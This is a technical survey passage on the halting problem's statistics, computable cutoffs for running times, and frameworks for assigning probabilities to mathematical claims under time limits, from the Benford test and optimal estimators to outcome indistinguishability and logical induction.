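For any positive error rate, however small, some algorithm achieves it at infinitely many string lengths n. The algorithm stores a number just below the highest value that the proportion of halting strings keeps coming close to as n grows. At suitable lengths, it runs all the strings until that proportion has halted, then declares that the rest never will. There is no general method for finding the number to store, so the theorem shows that the algorithm exists but not how to write it.

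An algorithm that may give no answer but must never be wrong has a harder task. Bienvenu and colleagues consider *effectively optimal* machines, for which a program that always finishes can translate programs from any other language, adding at most a constant number of bits. Lynch found that on such a machine, every algorithm of this kind leaves at least the same fixed proportion of programs unanswered at all but finitely many program lengths.

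Valmari also describes languages in which the compiler stops reading once it has a complete program and ignores the rest of the file. Most long texts then consist of a short program followed by ignored text, so a finite table of answers for short programs is enough to decide all but an arbitrarily small proportion of texts. The limits above do not apply to such a language because a program cannot use the extra text as data. However, no algorithm can fill in the table for every table size.

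### The proportion that halts

A reasoner who can't tell which programs halt may still want to know how many do. On an optimal machine, let ρₙ = Hₙ/2ⁿ⁺¹, which is almost exactly the proportion of strings of at most n bits that halt. Bienvenu and colleagues prove that no computable sequence of guesses r₁, r₂, r₃ and so on gets arbitrarily close to it. For every such sequence there is some ε > 0 with

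|ρₙ − rₙ| > ε for all large enough n.

The reason is the same as before. If rₙ were within 2⁻ᵈ of ρₙ for a large d, we could describe Hₙ in fewer bits than it requires by giving d and a small correction to the guess.

It follows that ρₙ, the proportion of programs that halt, has no limit and fluctuates forever. Suppose it converged to some number ρ. A computable sequence of guesses can sweep back and forth between 0 and 1 in ever finer steps, coming arbitrarily close to every number in between infinitely often. The guesses would then come arbitrarily close to ρ, and so to ρₙ, infinitely often, which contradicts the theorem. The limit points of ρₙ are also algorithmically random, even relative to a halting oracle.

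This undermines the comparison with the digits of π, for which a long-run frequency of a tenth is at least plausible. Programs on an optimal machine have no long-run halting frequency, and any rule she can compute for estimating the current frequency will be off by some fixed amount. But the theorem doesn't give that amount, so it may be too small to matter in practice.

Other machines behave differently. Calude and Stay note in *Most Programs Stop Quickly or Never Halt* that on the self-delimiting machines used to define Ω, the proportion of N-bit strings that are halting programs tends to 0, because more and more strings merely extend a shorter program that halts. They also mention Langdon and Poli's estimate that about 1/√N of the programs of length N halt on one machine.

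### How long to wait

A simple way to guess whether a program halts is to run it for a long time and assume that it never will if it hasn't by then. Let B(n) be the longest running time of any halting program of at most n bits on the optimal machine. This is a version of the Busy Beaver function that counts bits instead of states. Waiting B(n) steps is always enough for programs of at most n bits, but we might hope that a much shorter wait would be enough for nearly all of them.

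Bienvenu and colleagues calculated how much shorter the wait can be if we are willing to miss some halting programs. To miss only 2ⁿ⁻ᵏ of them, or about one in 2ᵏ of all the programs, we must wait about B(k) steps, where k may be off by an amount that grows only logarithmically with k and n. For example, if n is 100 and we wait B(50) steps, the number of programs still running that will eventually halt is 2⁵⁰, up to a constant factor.

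To see why the wait must be so long, suppose that after t steps at most 2ⁿ⁻ᵏ halting programs are still running. Someone who knows n, t and the exact number of these programs can compute Hₙ by running every program for t steps and adding that number to the count of programs that have halted. The number takes only n − k bits to write and Hₙ takes about n, so t must contain about k bits of information. The same is true of any longer wait, so every number from t upwards has a complexity of about k or more. Therefore t is larger than every number that a program much shorter than k bits can print, and the largest of those numbers is about as large as B(k).

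The wait need not be much longer than this, because we can use the first k bits of Hₙ to decide when to stop. We run all the programs until the number that have halted reaches the number written as those k bits followed by zeros. At most about 2ⁿ⁻ᵏ of the programs still running will ever halt. A program of about k bits, plus a few to specify n, can carry out this procedure, so the procedure takes no longer than B of that program's length.

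No computable waiting time can achieve this for every level of accuracy. To see this directly, let f(n) be any computable waiting time, and write a program that measures its own length n, counts past f(n) and stops. Suppose its instructions take 100 bits. The standard optimal machine allows any data to follow them, so at every length from 100 bits upwards, at least one program in 2¹⁰⁰ runs for longer than f(n) and then halts. This proportion is tiny, but it does not shrink as programs get longer.

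### Picking a running time as well

In 2006 Calude and Stay claimed that for any k one can compute a time T such that a program that has not halted by T has a probability of less than 2⁻ᵏ of ever halting. This seems to contradict the results above.

They pick two things at random, an N-bit program and a time i. All the programs are equally likely, and the times follow a distribution that a program can compute. For their main example they number all the programs and let tᵢ be the number of steps that the ith one takes to halt. The probability of time i is

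2^(−i)/(tᵢ × Υ),

or 0 if the ith program never halts. Here Υ is the sum of 2^(−i)/tᵢ over all the programs that halt, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. Unlike Ω, Υ is computable, because a program that has already run for a long time can add very little to the sum even if it halts later. The cutoff is

T > k − ⌊log₂ Υ⌋,

where the brackets mean rounding down to a whole number.

For an error level of one in 1,024, k = 10. If Υ is 0.3 on the machine being used, its logarithm rounds down to −2 and T must be greater than 12. A 100-bit program still running after 13 steps would then have less than one chance in a thousand of halting. The formula does not include the program's length, so the same would hold for a program of a million bits.

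The theorem bounds the probability that a *time* picked at random is late, not the chance that such a program halts in the ordinary sense. Under the assumed distribution, times after 12 have a total probability of less than 1/1,024, whatever the program does. For example, it is easy to write a program that counts to a million and then stops. That program is certain to halt, but the probability of picking a late time at which it halts is still less than 1/1,024. Valmari also attributes the result to the weights on the running times.

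Calude and Stay's introductory example shows the difference. Of the eight 3-bit programs on a small machine, two halt at step 1, one halts at each of steps 8, 14, 15 and 16, and two never halt. After five steps, six are still running and four of these will halt, so the ordinary probability that a program still running will halt is ⅔. To calculate this, we have to know that no program halts after step 16. For longer programs on a universal machine, the corresponding last step is the Busy Beaver value, which no program can compute in general.

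The two results are therefore compatible. Bienvenu and colleagues describe how long programs actually run, while Calude and Stay obtain a computable cutoff by assuming that running times have a computable distribution. If, for each program length, we could compute the distribution of running times among the halting programs on an optimal machine, we could compute a wait that missed at most one in 2ᵏ of those programs. No such wait is computable for every k, so the assumption is false for texts picked uniformly at random. Calude and Stay call it a working hypothesis that is crucial to their approach.

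### Why late stopping times are rare

They defended the hypothesis partly with a fact about complexity. If we add a counter to an N-bit program, it prints its own running time when it halts. The running time therefore has a complexity of at most N + c, where c is the length of the counter, and most very large numbers have a higher complexity than that. So a program that runs for long enough can stop only at rare, unusually simple times. Calude and Stay prove that the times at which an N-bit program can stop make up less than 2⁻ᵏ of the whole once the running time T satisfies

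T > 2^(2N + 2c + 1) + 1 and T > 2^(2 + 5·2ᵏ).

They put c at 2 or less. With c = 2, N = 100 and k = 10, the first condition requires about 2²⁰⁵ steps and the second requires about 2⁵¹²², a number with more than 1,500 digits. The other formula gave a cutoff of 13 steps for the same length and error level.

However, a program can be likely to stop even if possible stopping times are rare. For example, powers of two are rare among large numbers, but a program that always stops after 2¹⁰⁰⁰ steps is certain to stop.

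D'Abramo (2005), in *Asymptotic behaviour of Turing Machines*, explicitly made this step from rarity to probability. Fewer than 2ⁿ⁺¹ numbers have a complexity of at most n bits, so he gave an n-bit program a chance of less than about 2ⁿ⁺¹/t of halting exactly at a late time t. This assumes the running time is equally likely to be any number of the same length. He then gave the same bound for the chance of halting at t *or at any later time*, which doesn't follow because the sum of 1/t over all later times is infinite.

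D'Abramo (2006), in *Asymptotic behavior and halting probability of Turing Machines*, replaced this with an argument from Bayes' theorem. It starts from the chance that a random string of m bits has a complexity of exactly k, which is about 2ᵏ/2^(m + c + 1). He turned this round to find how long the output of a k-bit program is likely to be, in effect treating all output lengths as equally likely beforehand. The probability that the output has at least m bits comes out at about

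2^(−(m + c − k)).

If the output is the program's own running time and m is k + 50, the probability is at most about 2⁻⁵⁰. D'Abramo concluded that a k-bit program that halts will almost certainly halt within 2ᵏ⁺⁵¹ steps. For a 100-bit program, the limit is about 3 × 10⁴⁵ steps.

D'Abramo also considered two apparent counterexamples. A program of only about log₂ n bits can count to 2ⁿ⁺¹ − 2 and stop, which takes far longer than his limit allows. He replied that a probabilistic estimate does not apply when we can see from the code that the program will halt. That is reasonable for someone looking at a particular program, but it does not justify the estimate as a statement about random programs, because on an optimal machine a fixed proportion of all texts consist of a counting program followed by arbitrary data.

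The second counterexample is a short program that runs every program of up to n bits until the recommended cutoff, then prints a number larger than any of their outputs. If the cutoff were right for all of them, this program would print a number that no program of up to n bits can print, despite being that short itself. D'Abramo pointed out that the program is one of those it runs and is still running at the cutoff, so it wrongly classifies itself as never halting. He concluded that this removes the paradox, but it also makes the program another example of one that halts after the cutoff.

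### Learning the cutoff from a sample

In papers of 2018 and 2020, Calude and Dumitrescu proposed estimating the distribution of running times instead of assuming one. They used the idea of an *anytime algorithm*, which can give an answer whenever one stops it and gives better answers the longer it runs. Lemus, Acuña and colleagues (2021), in *Computable Model Discovery and High-Level-Programming Approximations to Algorithmic Complexity*, describe the method and apply it. The user chooses an error level ε, a smaller margin λ for the accuracy of the estimated distribution, and a probability δ that the sample is misleading. She then collects the running times of

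N ≥ (1/(2λ²)) × ln(1/δ)

independently chosen programs that halt. The longest running time in the sample becomes the cutoff, and she declares that any program still running at that point will never halt. With ε = 0.01, λ = 0.001 and δ = 0.01, she needs 2,302,586 halting programs.

The statistics do not depend on the shape of the distribution, which improves on the earlier approach, but the sample is difficult to collect. Anyone collecting it can recognise a halting program only by waiting until it halts. They have to stop waiting at some point, so the sample leaves out the slow programs they wanted to know about. Any procedure that sampled fairly from the halting programs of every length would provide a computable cutoff at every error level. Bienvenu and colleagues' limits rule this out on an optimal machine, even for procedures that use random choices.

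The error level also refers only to programs that halt. Someone with a program that is still running at the cutoff wants to know how likely it is to halt later. If a proportion h of all programs halt, and a proportion ε of those outlast the cutoff, Bayes' theorem gives

P(halts, given that it is still running) = hε/(hε + 1 − h).

For ε = 0.001, this is about 0.1% if half of all programs halt, but about 50% if 99.9% of them do. So she also needs to know the proportion that halt, and for an optimal machine, no program can estimate this proportion to arbitrary accuracy at every program length.

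Lemus and colleagues tried the method on IMP, a simple textbook programming language. They measured a program's length by the number of elements in its syntax and considered all 123,089,621 programs of length up to nine, 93% of which had length nine. They set ε = 0.001, λ = 0.0005 and δ = 0.001, which required a sample of 13,815,511 halting programs, and gave each program 10,000 steps to halt. None of the sampled programs ran for more than nine steps, far below the limit, which suggests that very few of these programs, if any, halt late. But a program with only nine elements has hardly any room for a loop that runs for a long time and then stops.

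### Counting on very small machines

For the smallest Turing machines, the Busy Beaver values are known, so we can find out exactly which machines halt. Zenil (2012), in *Computer Runtimes and the Length of Proofs*, examined machines with two symbols and a two-sided tape. There are 7,529,536 such machines with three states, and he counted 2,146,912 that halt:

| Steps before halting | Three-state machines | Proportion of those counted as halting |
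|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,075,648 | 50.1% |
| 2 | 614,656 | 28.6% |
| 3 | 263,424 | 12.3% |
| 4 | 97,216 | 4.5% |
| 5 to 14 | 95,968 | 4.5% |

The count is slightly too low because it stops at 14 steps, and the slowest three-state machine that halts runs for 21. The vast majority of the halting machines stop almost at once, and the number that halt at each step is roughly half the number at the step before. Zenil presents this as evidence for Calude and Stay's claim that programs stop quickly or never halt.

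Some of the pattern comes from the design of the machines. The first instruction has 14 possible forms and two of them halt, so exactly a seventh of all machines must halt at step 1. The halving can't continue in the same way for larger machines, so a rule fitted to the common cases gives little idea of how long the rare ones take. There are about 2.7 × 10¹³ five-state machines of this kind. If the number halting at each step kept falling by half, it would drop below one after about 45 steps, but the slowest machine that halts runs for 47,176,870 steps.

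Zenil ran a similar experiment on mathematical proofs. He generated simple systems of axioms, kept 607 that were consistent and had no redundant axioms, and had an automatic theorem prover try to prove or refute short formulas in each. Among the nearly 10,000 proofs, short ones were much more common than long ones, as with the running times. He suggested using such statistics to decide how long to let a theorem prover run. This is sensible for a large batch of similar formulas, but mathematicians' conjectures rarely resemble randomly generated formulas.

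### What this means for Goldbach's conjecture

Calude and Stay cite a program that searches for a counterexample to Goldbach's conjecture and is 3,484 bits long on one natural machine. If it has run for a very long time without halting, their cutoff might seem to give the probability that the conjecture is true.

D'Abramo thought that if someone showed that the corresponding program for the Riemann hypothesis had a probability above 99.9999999% of never halting, they could safely say that the hypothesis was almost certainly true. He found it surprising that a finite number of checks could support a claim about infinitely many cases, and he saw this as support for experimental mathematics. But he conceded that the method had little practical use, since interesting programs are much longer than 50 bits. For the Goldbach program, his limit of 2ᵏ⁺⁵¹ steps has more than a thousand digits.

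Calude and Stay were more cautious, for two reasons. The first is that the answer depends on the machine. Someone could build a universal machine on which the one-bit program "1" runs the whole search for a counterexample, which would make the cutoff based on program length very small. They could also build one that wastes an enormous number of steps for each useful one, so that the program passes the cutoff after checking hardly any numbers. Calude and Stay concluded that we need an "honest" machine and program, which count neither too much nor too little for each step of the computation, but they did not formally define honesty.

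Their second reason is that the cutoff based on possible stopping times grows exponentially with the length of the program. They considered it hopeless for programs of more than 100 bits, which include those for most interesting conjectures. Under their formula, with c = 2 and an error level of one in 1,024, the Goldbach program would have to run for about 2⁶⁹⁷³ steps, a number with 2,100 digits.

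Even with a fair machine and unlimited time, the reasoner would have a halting frequency for the wrong group of programs. Nobody picked the Goldbach program at random from all the texts of 3,484 bits, most of which have nothing to do with prime numbers. She knows what the program does and what would make it halt, and a frequency among random texts doesn't include that information.

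## Estimates under a time limit, from 2015

From 2015, some researchers required the forecasting program itself to find the right comparison group. They gave a program an infinite list of claims, with a fixed time limit for each, and judged it by how its probabilities behave far down the list instead of asking for the correct probability of any single claim. A program can therefore pass even if it does badly on the first trillion claims.

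*Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty and The Benford Test* (Garrabrant, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2015) numbers the sentences of set theory φ₁, φ₂, φ₃ and so on. It requires a program to output a probability for φ_N within a time limit fixed in advance as a function of N. The program usually has to answer before it could find a proof, unlike one that only approaches its answers in the limit.

### The Benford test

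Benford's law states that in many collections of numbers, a proportion log₁₀(1 + 1/d) begin with the digit d. About 30% begin with 1 and fewer than 5% with 9. The law is a theorem for the powers of 3. The number 3ᵏ begins with 1 exactly when the fractional part of k·log₁₀3 is below log₁₀2, and these fractional parts spread evenly between 0 and 1 as k grows.

The test uses a sequence of powers of 3 that grows extremely fast. The first term, 3↑¹3, is 3³, or 27. The second, 3↑²3, is 3²⁷, or 7,625,597,484,987. The third, 3↑³3, is a tower of exponents containing 7,625,597,484,987 threes, and Garrabrant and colleagues doubt that anyone will ever know its first digit. Someone who had to bet quickly would give a first digit of 1 a probability of log₁₀2, or about 0.301. A program passes the *Benford test* if its probabilities for "the first digit of 3↑ⁿ3 is a 1" tend to this number as n grows.

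A programmer could cheat by writing 0.301 into the program. The generalised test prevents this by requiring the right limit on every sequence of claims that looks like the tosses of a biased coin. Let S be an infinite set of claims, each of which set theory proves or refutes, and suppose that a program can recognise the members of S within T(N) steps. S is an *irreducible pattern* with probability p if there is a constant c such that, for every program W that picks out some of the claims in S within the same time limit,

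|proportion true among the first m claims picked − p| < c × (length of W in bits) × √(log log m)/√m

whenever W picks at least m claims and m is at least 3. The square roots come from the law of the iterated logarithm, which describes how far the frequency of heads strays from its expected value in a long run of tosses. Longer programs get more leeway because there are more of them, and some will fit by luck. Leaving out c, a 100-bit program may find a frequency up to 16 percentage points from p among a million claims, but less than two points from it among a hundred million. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that if coin tosses decided which claims were true, S would almost certainly be an irreducible pattern. That the first digits of 3↑ⁿ3 form one is a conjecture.

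### An algorithm that finds its own comparison group

To assign a probability to φ_N, the algorithm works as follows:

1. List every program shorter than log₂N bits that accepts the number N within T(N) steps. Each of these programs defines a group of claims that includes φ_N.
2. For each pair of programs X and Y on the list, go through the claims up to φ_N that belong to both groups. Spend T(N) steps looking for a proof or refutation of each, and stop at the first claim that remains unsettled. Let Q be the number of claims settled and F the proportion of them that are true.
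3. For each candidate probability P = 0, 1/N, 2/N, …, 1, calculate a penalty. It is the larger of the length of X and |F − P|·√Q/(length of Y × √(log log Q)).
4. For each P and Y, keep the lowest penalty that any X achieves. For each P, take the highest of these figures over all Y. Output the P for which the result is lowest.

X defines a comparison group, and Y narrows it. A probability does well if, for every short Y, there is some short X such that the known frequency in the group defined by X and Y together is close to that probability.

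Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the algorithm's probabilities tend to p on every irreducible pattern with probability p. Let Z be the program that recognises the pattern. If P is close to p, choosing X = Z keeps the penalty below some constant C, because no Y picks out a subgroup of the pattern whose frequency is far from p. If P stays a fixed distance from p, choosing Y = Z eventually pushes the penalty above C for every X. Any X longer than C bits already has a penalty above C. Only finitely many programs are shorter, and for each of them the joint group's frequency approaches p as more claims are settled, so the penalty for its distance from P keeps growing.

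The running time is at most a constant times T(N)·N⁴·log T(N), so the algorithm takes longer than the programs that might find patterns in the claims, but not vastly longer if T(N) is already large. The factor N⁴ makes it useless in practice. If the shortest program that recognises the Benford claims has 200 bits, the algorithm first tries it when N exceeds 2²⁰⁰, and may then run its inner loop about 2⁸⁰⁰ times. Evidence also accumulates slowly. The only known first digits in the sequence are those of 27 and 7,625,597,484,987, and neither is a 1, so people base their 30% estimate on ordinary powers of 3 instead.

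The theorem implies that if ψ is provable, the algorithm's probabilities for the sequence "ψ", "not not ψ", "not not not not ψ" and so on tend to 1, because the sequence is an irreducible pattern with probability 1. If ψ is independent, the probabilities may not converge. The paper left open whether any program could pass the generalised test and also approach coherent probabilities in this way. Logical induction, which Garrabrant and colleagues published in 2016, has coherent limiting probabilities and also learns pseudorandom frequencies of this kind.

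### Errors that no efficient test can detect

Kosoy and Appel (2016), in *Optimal Polynomial-Time Estimators*, imagine a friend who sees the number plate 7614829 and offers ten to one that the number is composite. About one number in 16 of that size is prime. This one is not divisible by 2, 3 or 5, which multiplies the chance that it is prime by 2 × 3/2 × 5/4, to about 24%. (Kosoy and Appel round earlier and get 22%.) Accepting the bet is therefore sensible, although the number is composite (271 × 28,099). They add that the example does not strictly fit their theory, because a polynomial-time algorithm can test whether a number is prime. Only a stricter time limit would leave any doubt.

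Their theory replaces the list of sentences with a random source of questions. For each size k, there is a probability distribution over questions x, and each question has a true answer f(x), which is 1 for yes and 0 for no. A polynomial-time program P gives each question a probability. Its score is the average of (P(x) − f(x))², and lower is better. If a tenth of some group of questions have the answer yes and P can't tell them apart, the best score comes from giving them all 0.1. P is an *optimal polynomial-time estimator* if, for every other polynomial-time program Q,

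average of (P − f)² ≤ average of (Q − f)² + ε(k),

where ε(k) shrinks faster than any fixed power of 1/k. Other versions of the definition allow slower rates.

An equivalent way to think about optimality is that nothing efficient can predict P's errors. Let S be an efficient test that takes the question and P's probability and outputs a number between −1 and 1. If the average of (P − f)·S is c, then replacing P with P − cS lowers the score by at least c². An estimator whose score can improve by at most ε must therefore have errors whose correlation with every test is at most √ε. (The correction may need a few extra bits to store c for each size.) In the other direction, for any rival Q,

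score of P − score of Q = 2 × average of (P − f)(P − Q) − average of (P − Q)².

P − Q is itself an efficient test, so if no test correlates with P's errors, no rival can do noticeably better.

Several familiar rules of probability follow. Among questions where P is between 0.6 and 0.7, about 60% to 70% have the answer yes, as long as such questions are common enough. This is because P's errors must not correlate with a test that outputs 1 on those questions and 0 on all others. If two properties exclude each other, the sum of their estimators is an estimator for "one or the other", because the errors add. Ratios of estimators give conditional probabilities. Any two estimators that pass the correlation test for the same problem agree closely on average. These guarantees hold across randomly drawn questions, so a few questions may still get absurd numbers.

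### A bit that is fixed and unpredictable

A pseudorandom generator shows how 1/2 can be the best forecast for something that is already determined. Suppose a generator stretches a random 100-bit seed into 1,000 bits, and a forecaster sees the first 999 and must predict the last. Normally only one seed produces those 999 bits, and that seed determines the last bit.

A forecast of 1/2 always scores 1/4. If an efficient program Q scored 1/4 − δ on average, we could use it to recognise the generator's output by giving Q the first 999 bits, comparing its forecast q with the last bit b, and accepting the string with probability 1 − (q − b)². On a truly random string, b is independent of q, so the average of (q − b)² is at least 1/4 and we accept with probability at most 3/4. On the generator's output, we accept with probability 3/4 + δ. But no efficient test can distinguish the two kinds of string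 by more than a negligible margin, so δ must be negligible. Therefore 1/2 is an optimal polynomial-time estimator for generators whose seeds grow with k. Kosoy and Appel prove a similar result from any *one-way function*, a function that is easy to compute but that no efficient program can reverse for more than a negligible fraction of random inputs.

This requires the problem to be hard on average. A problem can be hard in the usual sense because of a few difficult cases, even if an efficient program answers nearly every random case correctly. The best forecasts for a random question would then nearly always be close to 0 or 1.

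### Advice and solved examples

Kosoy and Appel prove that every problem of this kind, including whether a program halts, has an optimal estimator if the estimator can use *advice*. Advice is a string of bits, supplied in advance, that depends only on the question's size and the time allowance. A logarithmic number of bits is enough. In the proof, the advice is the short program that scores best within the time allowed. Finding that program can require knowing the answers, and for some problems no program can produce the advice.

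A second theorem gives an actual procedure when there is a *sampler*, an efficient program that produces random questions together with answers, or at least with estimates that are right on average. With a time allowance of K steps, the estimator runs every program of up to about log₂K bits on about (log₂K)² solved examples, for K steps each. It then applies the program with the lowest squared error to the new question. The estimator needs no advice if the sampler needs none. For K = 1,000,000, it tries about a million programs of up to 19 bits, which is too short for most programs of interest, on 722 examples each. This takes up to 7.6 × 10¹⁴ steps.

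Both theorems use a looser standard of optimality that averages over time allowances. By this standard, a problem counts as fully solved even if solving it takes quasi-polynomial time, such as n^(log₂n) steps. For n = 1,000, that is about 10³⁰ steps.

Without advice, an optimal estimator may not exist. Suppose that all questions of size k have the same answer, h(k), and that no efficient program can compute h. An optimal estimator P has to do about as well as a program that always outputs 0 and one that always outputs 1. At each size, one of these two programs is perfect, so P's error must be close to zero at every size, and rounding its output on a typical question would give h(k). If we can efficiently produce such questions, we can efficiently compute h, which contradicts the assumption. A single bit of advice for each size would avoid this problem. For the looser standard, Kosoy and Appel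 prove the same impossibility when no quasi-polynomial-time program can compute h.

### Forecasts that pass for real outcomes

Similar mathematics appeared a few years later in work on medical and legal risk scores. In *Outcome Indistinguishability*, Dwork, Kim and colleagues (2020) ask what it means to give one patient a 70% chance of surviving for five years, since she will live through those years only once and her outcome may already be determined. They propose calling a set of forecasts good if nobody with limited computing power can tell the real outcomes from outcomes drawn at random with the forecast probabilities.

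Let p(i) be the forecast for individual i. A test A receives a random individual together with either her real outcome or a simulated one, which is 1 with probability p(i). The forecasts are *outcome indistinguishable* for a class of tests if every A in the class satisfies

|P(A accepts, given real outcomes) − P(A accepts, given simulated outcomes)| ≤ ε.

If p*(i) is the true probability, which may be 0 or 1, the difference inside the bars equals the average of (p*(i) − p(i))·(A(i,1) − A(i,0)). So the condition again requires that forecast errors not correlate with any permitted test. Dwork and colleagues distinguish four levels of access for these tests. At the first, a test receives only the individual and the outcome. At the second, which is the level Kosoy and Appel use, it also receives the forecast. At the third, it can also obtain forecasts about other individuals, and at the fourth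 it can read the forecasting program's code.

A forecast can pass the tests without being close to the truth. In the generator example, a forecast of 1/2 passes every efficient test at the first level, although each true probability is 0 or 1.

We can build such forecasts by repeated correction:

1. Start with p(i) = 1/2 for everyone.
2. Look for a test A whose acceptance rate on real outcomes differs from its rate on simulated ones by more than ε. If there is none, stop.
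3. Let Δ be the real rate minus the simulated rate. Add (Δ/2)·(A(i,1) − A(i,0)) to each forecast, move any result outside the range from 0 to 1 back to the nearer end, and return to step 2.

Suppose the individuals are random seven-digit numbers and the outcome is whether a number is prime, which is true of 6.5% of them. A test that accepts whenever the outcome is "prime" accepts 6.5% of the real cases and 50% of the simulated ones, so the first correction lowers every forecast from 50% to about 28%. Further corrections bring it close to 6.5%. The test "even and prime" then shows that the forecasts for even numbers are too high, and "odd and prime" shows that those for odd numbers are too low. If ε is small, the forecasts end up near 0 for even numbers and 13% for odd ones.

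Each correction lowers the average of (p* − p)² by at least 3ε²/4. The average starts at no more than 1/4, so however complicated the truth is, there can be at most 1/(3ε²) corrections, or 3,333 for ε = 0.01.

### What the corrections cost

Dwork and colleagues measure computation by the size of the final forecasting circuit, which is the number of elementary logical operations it contains. In the table, s is the size of each test, c is a constant and d is the number of bits that describe an individual.

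| What tests may use besides the individual and the outcome | Size of circuit that is enough |
|---|---|
| Nothing more, or the forecast for that individual | c·s/ε² |
| Forecasts for up to q individuals of the test's choice | s·q^(c/ε²) |
| The code of the forecasting program | d^(2^(c/ε²)) |

The second row is much larger because each correction adds a copy of the previous forecasting circuit for every forecast the test uses. The circuit can grow by a factor of about 2q + 1 with each correction. With q = 10 and ε = 0.1, there are up to 33 corrections, and the circuit could grow by a factor of more than 10⁴³. In the third row, the tests may also grow by a fixed polynomial in the length of the code.

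Some growth of this kind is probably unavoidable. The evidence comes from counting *k-cliques*, sets of k points in a network that are all joined to each other. If the time this takes grows like the network's size raised to a power proportional to k, as it does with all known methods, then forecasts in the second row can require time that grows like d raised to a power proportional to 1/ε. The construction uses questions of increasing difficulty. A fast test can use the forecasts on easier questions to check the forecast on a harder one, so the forecasts have to be right even on questions that the test could not answer by itself.

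Later work reduces the size of the circuit in some cases. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), which studies debates between AI systems, constructs a circuit for more than two possible outcomes. With z outcomes and a tolerance of δ, the circuit needs at most a constant times z²/δ² gates, each of which may call one of the tests. In a 2022 method, the circuit size grows only in proportion to z, but has an extra factor equal to the logarithm of the number of tests. When the tests are neural networks, that logarithm can be as large as the number of their adjustable weights, so the new bound is better for small z.

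*Efficient and Private Property Testing via Indistinguishability* (2025) proves that forecasts can withstand tests larger than the program that makes them. For any fixed rule that sets how much larger the tests may be, some forecasting program withstands all tests up to the allowed size, and the program's own size has a bound that does not depend on the truth it imitates. If the rule allows tests at least q times the program's size, the result also covers tests that use q further forecasts. The bound may be huge, so the result doesn't conflict with the evidence from cliques.

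These figures leave out the work of finding a test that succeeds. The simplest way to find one is to try every test in the class on a sample of real outcomes. *Testing Distributions Against Bounded Distinguishers* (2026) bears on how large that sample must be, because it studies how many samples are needed to check whether any test in a given class can distinguish an unknown source from a known one. Let m be the sample size at which no test in the class can fit random labels with an accuracy much above ε. About m samples plus a term that grows like 1/ε² are enough, and at least about √m are necessary. For m = 10,000, the check therefore needs at least around 100 real outcomes.

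### Where the known answers come from

To check the probability she assigns to an open claim, a mathematician needs similar claims whose answers she knows, just as a hospital needs to know which patients survived five years to check its survival predictions.

She can sometimes produce solved questions by working backwards. For questions about the generator, she picks a seed and computes all 1,000 bits. For questions about the factors of large numbers, she multiplies primes. She can then score any forecasting program on these questions, even when she can't answer a question that somebody else has made. But she can score only the programs she tries, so the scores can't show that no efficient program beats 1/2. That claim rests on the assumption that the generator is pseudorandom.

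In other cases she can only settle small instances and assume that large ones behave the same way. The Benford algorithm does this, and the theorem about it holds only if the pattern continues.

For arbitrary sentences the supply is poor. A comment on *questions of reasoning under logical uncertainty* suggests estimating the chance that φ has a proof of at most k symbols and the chance that "not φ" has one, then using

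P(φ) = P(short proof of φ)/(P(short proof of φ) + P(short proof of "not φ")).

As k grows, this ratio tends to 1 if φ is provable and to 0 if φ is refutable, provided the axioms are consistent. If φ is independent, both true chances are 0 and the ratio reflects only the errors in the estimates. Training the estimator is also difficult. Generating random proofs produces many sentences with short proofs, but there is no known efficient way to produce, in the right proportions, sentences that certainly have no short proof. Kosoy and Appel's theorem with advice still applies, but the procedure that learns from solved examples does not. For a conjecture unlike any solved problem, there is no suitable sample at all. Kosoy and Appel leave aside sentences such as "there are no odd perfect numbers" because nobody knows how long a bet on one would take to settle.

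### If P equalled NP

*P* is the class of yes-or-no problems that a program can solve in polynomial time. *NP* is the class of yes-or-no problems in which every "yes" has a certificate that a program can check in polynomial time. Most researchers believe that NP is larger, but nobody has proved it.

If P equaled NP, one-way functions would not exist, and no pseudorandom generator could withstand polynomial-time tests. "Is there a seed beginning with 0 that produces these 999 bits?" is an NP question, since the seed is a certificate. A forecaster who could answer such questions efficiently could find the seed one bit at a time, so the best forecast for the last bit would change from 1/2 to 0 or 1. Whether a sentence has a proof of at most k symbols is also an NP question, so she could find any proof in time polynomial in its length. This would remove much of the uncertainty about theorems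 with reasonably short proofs, unless the polynomial were something like k¹⁰⁰.

She would still be uncertain about claims whose only proofs are very long, and about whether programs halt. She would probably know no more about the first digits of 3↑ⁿ3 than before, because nobody knows a short certificate for them.

A proof that P and NP differ would not guarantee that pseudorandom generators exist. It would show that every efficient program fails on some instances of certain NP problems, but those instances might be so rare that a randomly chosen instance is almost never one of them. Pseudorandom generators exist if and only if one-way functions do, and no one has proved that one-way functions exist.

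## The cost of logical induction and cheaper versions, from 2016

In *Logical Induction*, Garrabrant and colleagues treat probabilities as prices in a market where a share in a sentence pays one dollar if the sentence is true. Each day the market receives newly proved theorems and sets new prices, and programs called *traders* buy and sell shares. The sequence of prices is a *logical inductor* if no polynomial-time trader can make unlimited profits while risking only a bounded sum. Garrabrant and colleagues proved that a program can compute such prices, but they call its running time "abysmal".

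### Where the computing time goes

On day n, the algorithm has three expensive jobs:

1. It runs the first n traders on a list of all polynomial-time traders. Each one is a program with a polynomial that limits its steps. The polynomial may be n¹⁰⁰, which allows 10¹⁰⁰ steps on day 10.
2. It keeps each trader within a budget, so it must find out how much the trader could lose. To do this it goes through every way of marking the relevant sentences true or false that the theorems proved so far have not ruled out. If there are s basic sentences, meaning sentences not built from others with "and", "or" and "not", there can be 2ˢ markings, or about 10³⁰ for 100 sentences.
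3. It adds up the traders' orders, which depend on the prices, and looks for prices at which the combined order gains at most 2⁻ⁿ dollars under every marking. A fixed-point theorem guarantees that such prices exist but doesn't help to find them, so the algorithm tries one list of fractions after another. Even if three decimal places were enough, ten sentences would have about 10³⁰ possible price lists.

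Markets in ordinary events have a similar difficulty. *Complexity of Combinatorial Market Makers* covers bets on combinations of events and on orderings, such as the finishing order of a race. Under a popular pricing rule, computing exact prices is #P-hard even when traders can place only very limited kinds of bets. A #P-hard problem is at least as hard as counting the solutions to any problem whose solutions are quick to check.

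Garrabrant and colleagues give no formula for their algorithm's running time because it depends on the order in which the algorithm lists the traders and the fractions. If someone put a million idle traders after each useful one, the early days would require little computation, but the useful traders would arrive about a million times later. The time per day is therefore a poor measure of efficiency unless we also know how fast the prices improve, and Garrabrant and colleagues left the trade-off between the two open. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) likewise notes that the theory gives no effective estimate of how much computation a reasoner needs for a given task.

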